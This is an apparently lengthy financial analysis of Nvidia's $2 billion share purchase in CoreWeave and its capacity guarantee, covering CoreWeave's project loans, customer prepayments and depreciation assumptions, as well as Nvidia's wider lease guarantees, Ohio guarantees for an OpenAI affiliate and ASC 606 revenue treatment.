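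The $2 billion is money Nvidia has spent, while the $6.3 billion is roughly the most it would spend under the guarantee as first signed, so adding them to get "$8.3 billion of support" is misleading. If other customers rent all the reserved capacity through 2032, Nvidia's total outlay is $2 billion. If half of the capacity goes unsold throughout, the total is about $5.2 billion. It reaches $8.3 billion only if CoreWeave delivers all the reserved capacity and never resells any of it.

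Even then, the $2 billion and the payments under the guarantee wouldn't help CoreWeave equally. It can spend the $2 billion on anything, but it has to provide computing in return for the guarantee payments, and running and financing the machines would use up much of that money. Their total also leaves out any help with land and power, so it could understate Nvidia's eventual support.

The guarantee and the CoreWeave shares both expose Nvidia to weak demand for AI computing. If demand fell, more capacity would go unsold, making the guarantee expensive, and the shares would lose value. Nvidia would presumably be selling fewer chips at the same time.

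News reports have confused the two commitments. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia buys $2B worth of CoreWeave's stock to accelerate AI factory buildout* (2026) describes the $6.3 billion as an investment that bought Nvidia a 6.6 percent stake in September 2025. The $6.3 billion was a guarantee, and Nvidia received no shares for it. IFR seems to make a similar mistake when it refers to a $320 million investment by Nvidia, since that is the amount Nvidia had paid CoreWeave for computing services by the end of 2024.

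### Two billion dollars beside CoreWeave's plans

In February 2026, a month after the purchase, CoreWeave said its capital expenditure for the year would be $30 billion to $35 billion, up from $14.9 billion in 2025, according to Firstpost's *CoreWeave plunges on $35 bn spending surge despite revenue beat* (2026). Nvidia's $2 billion was about 6 percent of that, or roughly three weeks of spending. CoreWeave has since raised its plans further.

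Nvidia's $2 billion is small compared with the expected cost of the 5-gigawatt plan. SiliconANGLE cites a *Barron's* estimate that the project will cost more than $250 billion. Alex Platt, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, told IFR that CoreWeave might need as much as $80 billion in financing for it. These estimates measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that the final cost is highly uncertain. Nvidia's investment would cover less than 1 percent of the *Barron's* figure and 2.5 percent of Platt's. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, cited this small share to dismiss the charge of circular financing.

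Nvidia's $2 billion purchase was large compared with CoreWeave's equity, the book value of its assets minus everything it owes. Equity was $3.3 billion at the end of 2025, so the purchase increased it by about 60 percent. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $24.9 billion of debt and $4.8 billion of equity, or about $5 of debt for each dollar of equity. Without Nvidia's money, it would have had $2.8 billion of equity and, with the same debt, about $9 of debt for each dollar of equity.

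The purchase thus did little to pay for data centres directly and mainly served to make CoreWeave a safer borrower. Platt said the deal was "not about actually providing them the necessary capital to build". CoreWeave needed the help because its bonds had fallen below 90 cents on the dollar, which pushed its five-year borrowing cost above 12 percent. If Nvidia's backing lowered the interest rate on $80 billion of debt by one percentage point, CoreWeave would save $800 million a year, and the savings would exceed the $2 billion investment within three years.

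### How investors and analysts responded

CoreWeave's shares rose as much as 17 percent on 26 January and closed 5.7 percent higher. Its bonds also rallied, which lowered the rate investors would likely demand on new ones.

The cash alone can't explain the rise in CoreWeave's share price. The company had about 502 million shares of both classes before the sale, worth some $47 billion at $93 each. Selling another 23 million at a discount should have lowered the value of each share by about 25 cents. Instead the price rose by about $5.30, which added roughly $2.7 billion to the value of the existing shares. Investors apparently valued what the purchase implied, such as cheaper debt and further help from Nvidia, more than the money itself. DA Davidson also recommended the stock on the same day, which may have contributed to the rise.

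DA Davidson upgraded CoreWeave from neutral to buy and raised its price target from $68 to $110. According to FMP's *DA Davidson upgrades CoreWeave on rising confidence in derisking events* (2026), the bank cited growing demand for computing and a better chance of events that would make CoreWeave less risky. It had previously seen nothing likely to ease worries about the company's debts and its dependence on a few customers. Platt called Nvidia's investment a "vote of confidence" that would help CoreWeave borrow at better rates.

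Deutsche Bank upgraded CoreWeave's stock from hold to buy a day after the share purchase was announced, and raised its target from $100 to $140, but mainly for a reason other than the purchase. *Deutsche Bank Upgrades CoreWeave (CRWV) to Buy Ahead of Q4 2025 Report* (Fatima, 2026) explains that the bank expected forecasts of CoreWeave's revenue to rise during 2026 if the company delivered capacity to its customers on schedule. That depends on construction, which Nvidia's cash can help with only indirectly.

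CoreWeave's shares fell more than 8 percent in after-hours trading on 26 February, when the company announced its spending plans for the year. They recovered enough by April for Jane Street to pay $109 a share, then lost more than half their value in the three months to mid-November. On 12 November they traded at $57.44, even after a 13 percent jump that morning, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Climbs 13% as AI Infrastructure Names Rally Together* (2026). At that price, the shares Nvidia had bought for $2 billion were worth about $1.3 billion. If Nvidia had sold none of its shares, its whole stake was worth about $2.7 billion. That was more than the roughly $2.35 billion it seems to have paid in total, because it had bought its first shares cheaply.

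## How CoreWeave turns equity, contracts and loans into chip purchases

Nvidia bought its shares from the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc. Subsidiaries buy many of the chips, using loans that each depend on particular customer contracts, so lenders supply far more of the money than shareholders do. Results published by CoreWeave (2026) show where its cash came from in the first half of 2026, the period that includes Nvidia's $2 billion:

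| Source of cash | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| New debt | $16.7 billion | 72% |
| Operations, including customers' advance payments | $3.7 billion | 16% |
| Shares sold to Nvidia | $2.0 billion | 8% |
| Shares sold to Jane Street | $1.0 billion | 4% |

CoreWeave spent $14.1 billion on property and equipment in those six months and $5.2 billion on repaying older debt.

### One loan, step by step

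In May 2026 a CoreWeave subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, agreed to borrow up to $3.1 billion through a delayed-draw term loan (DDTL), which the borrower takes in instalments as it buys equipment. CoreWeave has published the main terms.

CoreWeave signed the customer contracts before it took out the loan, so lenders could estimate how much money would come in and for how long. The loan pays for machines dedicated to two customers, which CoreWeave (2026) describes as large but "non-investment grade", meaning that rating agencies consider them more likely to default than a company like Microsoft.

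The subsidiary then borrowed against the contracts and the machines it was about to buy. Lenders have a claim on nearly everything it owns and on the shares in it, and the parent guarantees the whole loan. The subsidiary could draw money until September 2026 and paid 0.5 percent a year on any part of the loan it hadn't drawn. On the money it has drawn, it pays interest at 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. It must repay the full loan by 15 November 2031.

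The subsidiary uses this money to buy GPU servers and the equipment that connects and cools them. Nvidia is therefore usually paid near the start of a project, while the lenders wait for customers to pay.

Once the machines work, customers' payments cover the running costs and then the loan. From October 2026 at the latest, the cash left after running costs must be at least 1.35 times the loan payments. Whatever remains can normally go to the parent, which has its own overheads and bond interest to pay.

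Suppose a subsidiary buys $1 billion of equipment under these terms and lenders fund 80 percent of it. (The real percentage isn't public. For its March 2026 loan, CoreWeave says only that the limit depends on the equipment's cost, the expected income and conditions at each site.) If SOFR is 4 percent, the interest rate is 8.5 percent a year. Repaying $800 million in equal monthly instalments over five years then costs about $197 million a year, including interest. To pass the 1.35 test, the project needs $266 million a year after running costs. After loan payments, that leaves $69 million a year for the parent, which put in the other $200 million.

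All this assumes that the machines start on time. According to CoreWeave, repayments on the March loan, which a different subsidiary took out, normally begin after June 2027 but can start earlier if a data centre misses its delivery date. The subsidiary could then owe instalments on machines that no customer is paying for yet.

After the data centre delay of autumn 2025, lenders eased the terms of an earlier CoreWeave loan for equipment serving OpenAI, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* (tscsw, 2026). On 31 December they postponed the first test of income against loan payments to October 2027 and let CoreWeave make up shortfalls with its own money. A parent company may therefore need spare equity after a project starts as well as before. The author, who recommends betting against CoreWeave, sees the change as a sign of stress but concedes that banks often treat construction projects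 this way.

### Whose credit the lenders rely on

CoreWeave agreed three of these loans between March and August 2026:

| | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers | Meta | Two large companies below investment grade | A mix of AI, financial and technology companies |
| Moody's rating | A3 | Ba2 | Ba2 |
| Interest above SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.50 points | 5.50 points |
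| Final repayment | March 2032 | November 2031 | After about five years |

(The March rate applies to the $4.5 billion of that loan with a floating rate. The rest has fixed rates, set two points above US government bonds.)

The March loan is the cheapest of the three, even though the parent is liable for it only in narrow cases such as fraud. Lenders accepted this because they expect to be repaid from Meta's payments, and Meta is a much safer debtor than CoreWeave. CoreWeave calls the loan the first investment-grade financing secured by this kind of computing equipment and a customer contract. Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, argues that the customers' credit really backs such loans, with the hardware as "a recovery floor".

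The loans fit that argument well. CoreWeave borrowed twice in less than two months, in March and May, to buy similar equipment, and it paid twice the interest margin when its customers were weaker. On $3.1 billion, the extra 2.25 percentage points come to about $70 million a year.

Lenders also seem to want a larger cushion from weaker customers. tscsw reports that the rating agency DBRS based its rating of the March loan on income of 1.20 times the loan payments, so income could fall about 17 percent and still cover them. The May loan requires income of at least 1.35 times payments, which leaves room for a 26 percent fall.

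Loans like the one in March have lowered CoreWeave's borrowing costs. Its oldest delayed-draw loan still has an effective interest rate of 15 percent, while the March loan's is 7 percent, including fees. But some of the March loan's protection for lenders comes at the parent's expense. If CoreWeave breaches its contract with Meta badly enough for Meta to cancel, the subsidiary must keep its spare cash rather than send it to the parent, even if it is still making every loan payment. tscsw concludes that the loan is good for its lenders and bad for CoreWeave's shareholders. That seems too gloomy as a general verdict, because shareholders also benefit from borrowing at 7 percent instead of 15.

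In the August loan, by contrast, lenders took a risk on the chips themselves, because the loan lasts about five years and the customer contracts behind it last about three on average. If CoreWeave borrowed the same $800 million at 9.5 percent and repaid it in equal instalments over five years, it would still owe about $365 million after three. To repay that, it would have to renew the contracts or rent the machines to someone else.

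### Where Nvidia's support enters

Nvidia's share purchase helps fund the part of a project that lenders won't. In the $1 billion example, the parent company must supply $200 million, which can come from new shares, unsecured bonds, customer prepayments or earlier projects. Unsecured bonds give holders no claim on particular machines, so they cost more than project loans backed by contracts with strong customers. CoreWeave's ordinary bonds had an effective interest rate of about 10 percent at the end of March 2026. Shares carry no interest, but issuing them reduces existing shareholders' percentage ownership of the company.

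The capacity guarantee could help later if machines lost their customers, because a lender might count Nvidia's promise as income that would replace a lost contract. However, there is no public evidence that lenders do so. CoreWeave's summary of the May loan lists the guarantees and the collateral without mentioning Nvidia's promise. Its description of the March loan doesn't mention the promise either, nor does the August announcement by CoreWeave (2026). CoreWeave has blacked out parts of the May credit agreement, so the promise could conceivably play some role there. But CoreWeave would have good reason to advertise such support, because KBRA, a credit rating agency, treats the payment obligation of a "support provider" as one factor that can determine the risk of chip-backed debt, and few companies would make a stronger support provider than Nvidia.

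Nvidia's guarantee would have been little use for the March and May loans. Those loans pay for machines that particular customers have reserved for years, while the guarantee seems to cover separate capacity. It would be most useful for the August loan, because those machines may need new customers before the loan ends. Yet lenders charged a percentage point more than in May for a loan with the same ratings, and CoreWeave describes them as willing to "underwrite renewal risk". They would have had less reason to charge extra if they expected Nvidia to rent the machines. The comparison is imperfect because borrowing may have become more expensive for all companies like CoreWeave over the summer.

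The guarantee may still help lenders indirectly by making the parent's income steadier, which would reassure the parent's bondholders and make its guarantee of the May loan somewhat stronger. No published figure shows how large this effect is.

Suppliers also lend to CoreWeave more directly. At the end of March, it owed $5.0 billion at an effective rate of 10 percent under financing arrangements with equipment manufacturers and software vendors, a fifth of its total debt. This is also vendor financing, but CoreWeave doesn't say which suppliers provided it. Much of it may come from the companies that build the servers.

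Nvidia's part in this could grow. In November 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would supply most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). The partners' capital could come as loans, later payment dates or more share purchases, which would have quite different effects. Nvidia had also announced a plan in August with the large investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilise $500 billion of financing for AI infrastructure in general (Fortune, 2026).

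### How much equipment $2 billion can support

If lenders fund 80 percent of each project and the parent company funds the rest, Nvidia's $2 billion could support at most $10 billion of equipment. The maximum would be $6.7 billion if lenders funded 70 percent, and $20 billion if they funded 90 percent.

So a purchase that covers only about 5 percent of CoreWeave's planned spending in 2026 could, in principle, support about a quarter of it. This is the best argument for taking the $2 billion seriously despite its size. Still, $10 billion assumes that the parent puts every dollar into new projects and spends none on overheads or old debts. Not all of the $10 billion would go to Nvidia, either, because the equipment includes parts from other companies. (On the other hand, the parent could issue bonds on the strength of the new equity and use that money for projects as well, which would push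 the total above $10 billion.)

The additional effect is smaller if other investors would have bought shares in Nvidia's place:

| Part of the $2 billion that others would have supplied | Extra equity due to Nvidia | Extra equipment, with 80% loans |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Half | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Three-quarters | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| All | Nothing | Nothing |

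CoreWeave clearly had other investors by spring. Its second-quarter results list a "$1 billion strategic investment", which was Jane Street's share purchase in April. In the same quarter, CoreWeave also raised more than $10 billion from unsecured debt and convertible bonds (bonds that holders can exchange for shares). But Jane Street was also a customer. tscsw lists a $6 billion contract with it among CoreWeave's new business in April, so Jane Street had an interest in seeing its supplier well funded.

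It is harder to know who else would have bought $2 billion of shares in January, when CoreWeave's bonds were trading at a steep discount. Other investors might have bought them at a lower price. If CoreWeave had sold the same number of shares for 20 percent less, it would have raised $1.6 billion, or $400 million less. If loans cover 80 percent of equipment purchases, that $400 million supports $2 billion of equipment. Nvidia's investment therefore probably added an amount much closer to $2 billion of equipment than to $10 billion, unless it persuaded later investors to come in.

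### The position in late 2026

CoreWeave's revenue, debts and losses all grew in the third quarter of 2026:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating result | $49 million loss | $207 million profit |
| Net interest | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Debt at end of quarter | $35.1 billion | $46.9 billion |
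| Backlog at end of quarter | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave plans $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from the $31 billion to $35 billion it expected in May, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Part of the increase comes from getting equipment earlier than planned. Global Data Center Hub calculates in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) that CoreWeave's cash spending on equipment exceeded its operating cash flow by about $7.5 billion in the third quarter.

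The parent company has found it harder to borrow its share of project costs. By November investors were demanding yields above 16 percent on some CoreWeave bonds. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, said CoreWeave wouldn't issue more unsecured parent-level debt at such yields through 2027, Dina reports. It was also preparing another loan backed by customer contracts, with an expected yield of 7 to 7.5 percent. Lenders were thus still willing to fund contracts with good customers, though they had grown wary of CoreWeave itself.

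### Customers as a source of capital

Customers are covering some of the gap by paying in advance. At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had $9.7 billion of deferred revenue, which is money received for services it hasn't yet provided. The balance grew by another $2.1 billion in the third quarter, when operations brought in $2.0 billion of cash in total. Without the new advances, operations would have used slightly more cash than they produced, partly because customers' unpaid bills grew by $1.7 billion.

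CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, nearly as much as the $9.4 billion in cash it spent on equipment in the third quarter. Over $3 billion of these prepayments and deposits relates to machines already in operation. The rest presumably helps pay for new machines and could replace some of the equity or bonds the parent company would otherwise need.

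Prepayments are a cheap source of funding for CoreWeave. Its debt costs 7.9 percent a year on average, so receiving $1 billion one year early saves about $79 million in interest if it gives nothing in return. It may well give something, such as a lower price, but it hasn't disclosed any discounts. A company like Meta can borrow far more cheaply than CoreWeave, so both could gain if Meta paid early in exchange for a discount. Customers may also pay early to secure GPUs while they are scarce.

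24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) correctly stresses that the prepayments don't count as debt, but CoreWeave still owes those customers computing. If a customer pays in 2026 for computing in 2028, CoreWeave will have to run the machines in 2028 without receiving that cash again, and it will still owe its lenders their instalments. Prepayments therefore help most while they keep growing. When they slow down, CoreWeave will be serving many customers who have already paid.

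In early 2025 CoreWeave reclassified a $230 million customer deposit, apparently the one from Magnetar, as debt. At the end of March 2026 it owed $281 million on a Magnetar loan, at an effective interest rate of 12 percent.

### Whether the machines earn more than the debt costs

Sceptics can point to CoreWeave's own accounts, which show that its net interest in the third quarter was about four times its operating profit. Adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and a few other costs, was $379 million, or 10.4 percent of revenue. It would have needed to be about 23 percent to cover the interest. For the fourth quarter, CoreWeave forecast interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion, and its full-year guidance implies adjusted operating profit of $747 million to $847 million for the quarter. That would still leave a shortfall, though a smaller one than in the third quarter.

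Defenders can answer that CoreWeave borrows before its machines start earning revenue. At the end of March 2026, about $9.6 billion of its $40.9 billion of property and equipment was still under construction. Accounting rules partly adjust for this, because CoreWeave adds some of the interest on unfinished projects to the cost of the assets instead of counting it in the quarter's expenses. But a company that doubles in size every year will always have many machines that have only just started, so its overall results are a poor guide to whether a typical project makes money over its whole life.

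The $1 billion project shows what the answer depends on. It earns $266 million a year after running costs, just enough to pass the lenders' test. The return depends on how long the machines keep earning after the five-year contract:

| Income in the sixth year | Yearly return on the $1 billion |
|---|---|
| None | about 10% |
| Half as much as before | about 13% |
| Same as before | about 15% |

Lenders provide 80 percent of the money at a cost of 8.5 percent. If the parent borrowed the remaining 20 percent by selling bonds at 16 percent, the total cost of finance would be 10 percent, and the project would roughly break even unless the machines earned something in the sixth year. If customer prepayments with no discount replaced the bonds, the total cost would be 6.8 percent, and the project would make money without a sixth year. These calculations leave out taxes and the parent's overheads,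 so real projects need somewhat higher returns.

Small shortfalls also reduce the return sharply. If income were 10 percent lower throughout and the machines earned nothing after five years, the return would fall to about 6 percent, less than the interest rate on the loan. The project would fail the 1.35 test but could still make every loan payment, so lenders could be right to fund it even if it turned out badly for shareholders.

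CoreWeave's assumption that its equipment has a useful life of six years also affects its reported profits, through depreciation, the share of the equipment's cost that it counts as an expense each year. A $300,000 server adds $50,000 a year to expenses over six years, but would add $75,000 a year over four. CoreWeave's depreciation and amortisation, most of it on computing equipment, came to $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A four-year life would have added at least $500 million to that quarter's expenses and made its small operating loss more than ten times as large, without changing the cash it spent.

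CoreWeave replies mainly by pointing to what customers pay for older chips. According to Global Data Center Hub, executives said that the company's Ampere and Hopper chips, generations Nvidia introduced in 2020 and 2022, rented for 30 to 50 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. Critics who expect GPUs to become nearly worthless within three or four years have trouble explaining why customers would pay more for six-year-old ones. CoreWeave also presents the August loan as a sign that lenders trust the chips' long-term value, and those lenders could lose money if older machines stopped bringing in revenue.

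The prices are good evidence that six years is possible, but they come from a severe shortage. Global Data Center Hub notes that the figures come from executives' comments rather than a published price index, and that scarcity pricing ends when supply catches up. Ampere chips are ageing while buyers can't get enough of the newer generations. The chips CoreWeave is buying in 2026 will reach their sixth year around 2032, and by then the Rubin chips may have to compete with far more machines that are better than they are.

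## Similar commitments to other cloud companies and how Nvidia reports them

CoreWeave is one of several companies whose unsold computing capacity Nvidia has promised to buy. These promises total $36 billion in Nvidia's August quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026), nearly six times the initial value of the CoreWeave order. Nvidia has also promised to cover certain customers' rent if they default, and it has signed leases on data centres that it expects other companies to use.

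The table gives the amounts for 26 July 2026, except that Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees in August.

| Commitment | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | When a cloud company delivers capacity and doesn't sell it to others |
| Cloud services for Nvidia's own research | $29 billion | As it receives the service |
| Data centre leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | When the leases start, if nobody has taken them over |
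| Lease guarantees for AI cloud companies | $3.5 billion | If a cloud company defaults on its rent |
| Ohio guarantees for an OpenAI affiliate | up to $105 billion | If the affiliate defaults after its leases start |

These add up to $193.5 billion, but the total isn't very informative. Nvidia will almost certainly spend the $29 billion, on computing it wants, but it may never spend anything on the Ohio guarantees.

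Nvidia's largest commitment, $279 billion in July, is to its suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing. By late October it had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Some headline totals include this money, although it doesn't support customers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's October commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting the suppliers' $390 billion leaves $150 billion, close to Nvidia's July total of $143 billion for everything except supplies and guarantees. So the $540 billion probably excludes the guarantees, which had risen to $118 billion by October.

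### How an AI cloud agreement works

A cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting computing capacity from it for several years. The cloud company can take the capacity back without Nvidia's consent and sell it to someone who pays more. Nvidia's remaining commitment shrinks when other customers use the capacity, but also when Nvidia uses it for its own research, so a falling total doesn't necessarily mean that the cloud company has found outside customers.

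Nvidia also receives part of what the outside customers pay, if the deal meets certain criteria. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia has committed to $100 million a year and its share is 10 percent. If other customers rent all the capacity for $120 million, Nvidia pays nothing and collects $12 million. If they rent half for $50 million, Nvidia pays $50 million for the rest and collects $5 million. If nobody rents any, it pays the full $100 million. In effect, Nvidia has agreed to carry much of any loss in exchange for a small share of the profits.

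In August 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, described this kind of deal to analysts as a guaranteed minimum payment and said of Nvidia's investments in partners that "our risk is limited" (Fortune, 2026). The agreements do limit how much Nvidia could owe, but a glut of computing would leave many cloud companies with unsold capacity at the same time, so Nvidia can't expect good results at one to offset bad results at another.

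The CoreWeave order works much the same way, but CoreWeave hasn't mentioned a revenue share in its public descriptions of it. If the order has none, Nvidia has since obtained better terms from at least some other cloud companies.

### Which line contains the CoreWeave order

Nvidia doesn't name CoreWeave in its note on commitments, so the filing doesn't show which line contains the order. The terms suggest it is in the line for AI cloud agreements, because Nvidia describes the other cloud services only as infrastructure for developing its open AI models and its software for self-driving vehicles.

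The payment schedules point the same way. Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so its fiscal 2027 runs to January 2027:

| Fiscal year | AI cloud agreements | Cloud services for own research |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | less than $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2028 | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| 2029 | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| 2030 | $7 billion | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $6 billion | $4 billion |
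| 2032 and later | $9 billion | $1 billion |

The CoreWeave order fits much more easily among the AI cloud agreements than among the services for Nvidia's own research. It runs to April 2032, which is in fiscal 2033. At its average rate of $0.95 billion a year, about $1.1 billion of it would fall in the last row, which covers fiscal 2032 onward. That is nearly all that Nvidia owes for the research services in that period.

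The top row shows that Nvidia expected to owe AI cloud companies less than half a billion dollars in total between late July 2026 and the end of January 2027. The full CoreWeave block would cost about that much by itself. If the order does belong in this table, CoreWeave had probably resold much of the block for those months or hadn't yet delivered it, which agrees with the other evidence that Nvidia has had to buy little.

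Nvidia may have first reported the CoreWeave order in a different line. In the quarter when Nvidia signed the order, its multi-year cloud service agreements rose from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion, according to Boardroom Alpha. The order could explain almost half of that increase. By July 2026, the two lines for cloud services totaled $65 billion, two and a half times the earlier $26.0 billion. The CoreWeave order makes up at most $6.3 billion of this total, so most of the growth since then came from other deals.

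### Helping customers rent buildings

Data centre developers provide a site, an electricity connection and a building without computers, which the industry calls land, power and shell. Like CoreWeave, many AI cloud companies struggle to reassure developers and their lenders that they can pay the rent.

Nvidia has dealt with this problem in two ways. It guarantees cloud companies' leases, and has to pay only if the company defaults. It has also signed about $20 billion of leases in its own name, with terms of about 15 years, starting between fiscal 2028 and 2029. Jon Peddie Research reports that Kress said Nvidia expects to "reassign these leases to third parties". Until it does, Nvidia is the tenant, and if it can't find anyone to take over a lease, it will owe rent on a building it didn't want for itself. These leases are a firmer commitment than the guarantees, though they have attracted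 much less attention.

In July, Nvidia could have owed at most $3.5 billion under its guarantees of AI cloud companies' leases. The companies had put $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, to cover part of any loss. The maximum Nvidia could owe falls as the companies pay their rent over five to seven years.

Nvidia's total guarantees grew by $9.5 billion in three months, reaching $118 billion by late October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Ohio still accounted for $105 billion, so the rest nearly quadrupled, from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Bond investors became more worried about CoreWeave in the same quarter. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

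### A guarantee paid for with warrants

A cloud company that is short of cash can pay for a guarantee with warrants, which give the holder the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price for some years. Suppose a cloud company rents a building for $200 million a year for five years, and Nvidia guarantees the full $1 billion in rent. The company puts $200 million in escrow, about the same proportion as in Nvidia's real guarantees. It also gives Nvidia warrants, initially worth $60 million, to buy 10 million shares at $20 each.

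If the company does well and its shares reach $50, Nvidia can use its warrants to buy them for $20 each. The warrants are then worth $300 million, and Nvidia has paid no rent. If the company goes bankrupt after two years, the warrants are worthless and $600 million of rent remains. The escrow covers $200 million of that, and Nvidia owes up to $400 million, less whatever a new tenant pays.

Warrants are thus an odd way to pay for insurance, because they lose their value in exactly the cases where Nvidia has to pay. A normal insurer collects its premium in cash and still has it when a claim arrives. Nvidia may accept warrants anyway because its chips will probably fill the building, and the profit on those chips is likely to far exceed the value of the warrants.

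Nvidia received warrants in the quarter that ended in July 2026. They cover shares in publicly traded companies, last three to five years and were worth $824 million at the end of the quarter. Nvidia doesn't name the companies or say what it gave them in return. It probably didn't receive the warrants in return for new lease guarantees, because the most it could owe under its lease guarantees was almost the same in July as in January. The warrants may have come with AI cloud agreements or other deals.

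Nvidia recorded these warrants as an asset but deferred most of the matching benefit instead of counting it as immediate profit. In the example, it would defer most of the $60 million. It would record later changes in the warrants' value under "other income", separately from chip sales.

### The Ohio guarantees

The largest guarantee is for OpenAI, which isn't a cloud company. SB Energy is building a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where an OpenAI affiliate will lease data centres with about 4.25 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Nvidia guarantees part of what the affiliate will owe. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

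Nvidia had discussed a much larger commitment. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the talks in July covered a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, along with $350 billion in chip financing. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) puts the reduced guarantee at less than $120 billion, and Nvidia's filing gives the cap as $105 billion. Part of the reduction reflects a smaller project. The cap is about $25 billion per gigawatt, the same as in the July proposal, so Nvidia seems to have reduced the total without making the terms less generous. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

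Nvidia's exposure will build up slowly because SB Energy plans nine phases, and each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that phase starts. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, so probably none of the $105 billion is in force at the end of 2026. Kress added in November that financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment must be under way before the guarantee applies, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

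Once a phase is running, the guaranteed amount should fall over the phase's 20-year lease. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia would stay exposed for as long as OpenAI remained a risky debtor.

Accounts differ on what Nvidia would pay for under its Ohio guarantee. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, says it guarantees the data centres' value, not OpenAI's rent. The agreement's name, "residual value guaranty", is consistent with this, and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* says it covers the costs of data centres, power and transmission. But in its note on commitments, Nvidia describes guarantees of "defined portions of lease and power payments" that apply after certain defaults by the tenant.

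The two descriptions may both be accurate. If OpenAI's affiliate defaulted when $10 billion of guaranteed costs remained, and the site was worth only $7 billion to a new tenant or buyer, Nvidia might owe the missing $3 billion. It would be covering a loss in the site's value, but only because OpenAI had failed to pay. Nvidia's risk therefore depends on both OpenAI's ability to pay and the site's value if it can't, so the claim that the guarantee doesn't cover OpenAI is misleading.

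The Ohio guarantees also make up most of the estimated total of Nvidia's support for cloud companies. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for companies that expand the market for its chips. The comparison fits in one respect, since both lend their credit to weaker institutions. But the $170 billion almost certainly includes the Ohio guarantees, because Nvidia's AI cloud agreements, its leases for other companies and its July lease guarantees together come to only about $60 billion. That is still a large sum, and the group of companies keeps growing. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia was in talks in October to back another cloud company, Firmus, whose stock market listing had failed.

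### When a chip sale counts in full

Nvidia can count the full price of a chip sale as revenue even if it also pays the customer, as long as the payment buys a separate good or service at a fair price. Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard on revenue, a seller subtracts payments to a customer from revenue, as it would a discount, unless it gets a distinct good or service in return. "Distinct" means roughly that the seller could benefit from the good or service independently of the original sale. If the seller pays more than fair value, it subtracts the excess, and if it can't reasonably estimate the fair value, it subtracts the whole payment.

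Suppose Nvidia sells a cloud company $100 million of chips and pays it $30 million for computing:

| What Nvidia gets for $30 million | Chip revenue | Expense for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing worth $30 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| Computing worth $20 million | $90 million | $20 million |
| Nothing distinct, or something it can't value | $70 million | None |

Nvidia keeps $70 million in every case, before the cost of making the chips. If it misclassified the payment, its sales would look too large, but its total profit over the life of the deal wouldn't change. The error would still matter because investors watch Nvidia's sales growth closely.

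The rule still applies when Nvidia sells through server manufacturers, as it does with CoreWeave, because the standard also covers payments to companies that buy the seller's goods from its direct customers.

A similar principle applies to shares. When Nvidia buys a customer's shares at fair value, it has no discount to subtract from revenue. It bought its CoreWeave shares in January 2026 at a discount, so it didn't overpay. Guarantees can reduce revenue too. If a seller includes a guarantee with a sale, it normally has to treat part of the price as payment for the guarantee. For example, if Nvidia sold $100 million of chips together with a guarantee worth $2 million, it would book $98 million of chip revenue.

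Under ASC 606, Nvidia has sold the chips only if the buyer gains control of them. To judge this, accountants look at who has legal title and possession, who must pay, and who bears the main risks and rewards of ownership. Critics have a reasonable point about risks and rewards, because under an AI cloud agreement Nvidia bears part of the risk that customers won't rent the machines, and may share the revenue if they do. In that respect, Nvidia looks a little like an owner renting out its own chips.

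The other signs point firmly towards a sale. The cloud company owns the machines, decides who uses them and has to pay for them even if nobody rents them. US rules might treat the deal as a loan if Nvidia had sold particular machines and then rented the same ones back for most of their useful lives. That case is harder to make because the cloud company can take capacity away from Nvidia and give it to another customer whenever it likes.

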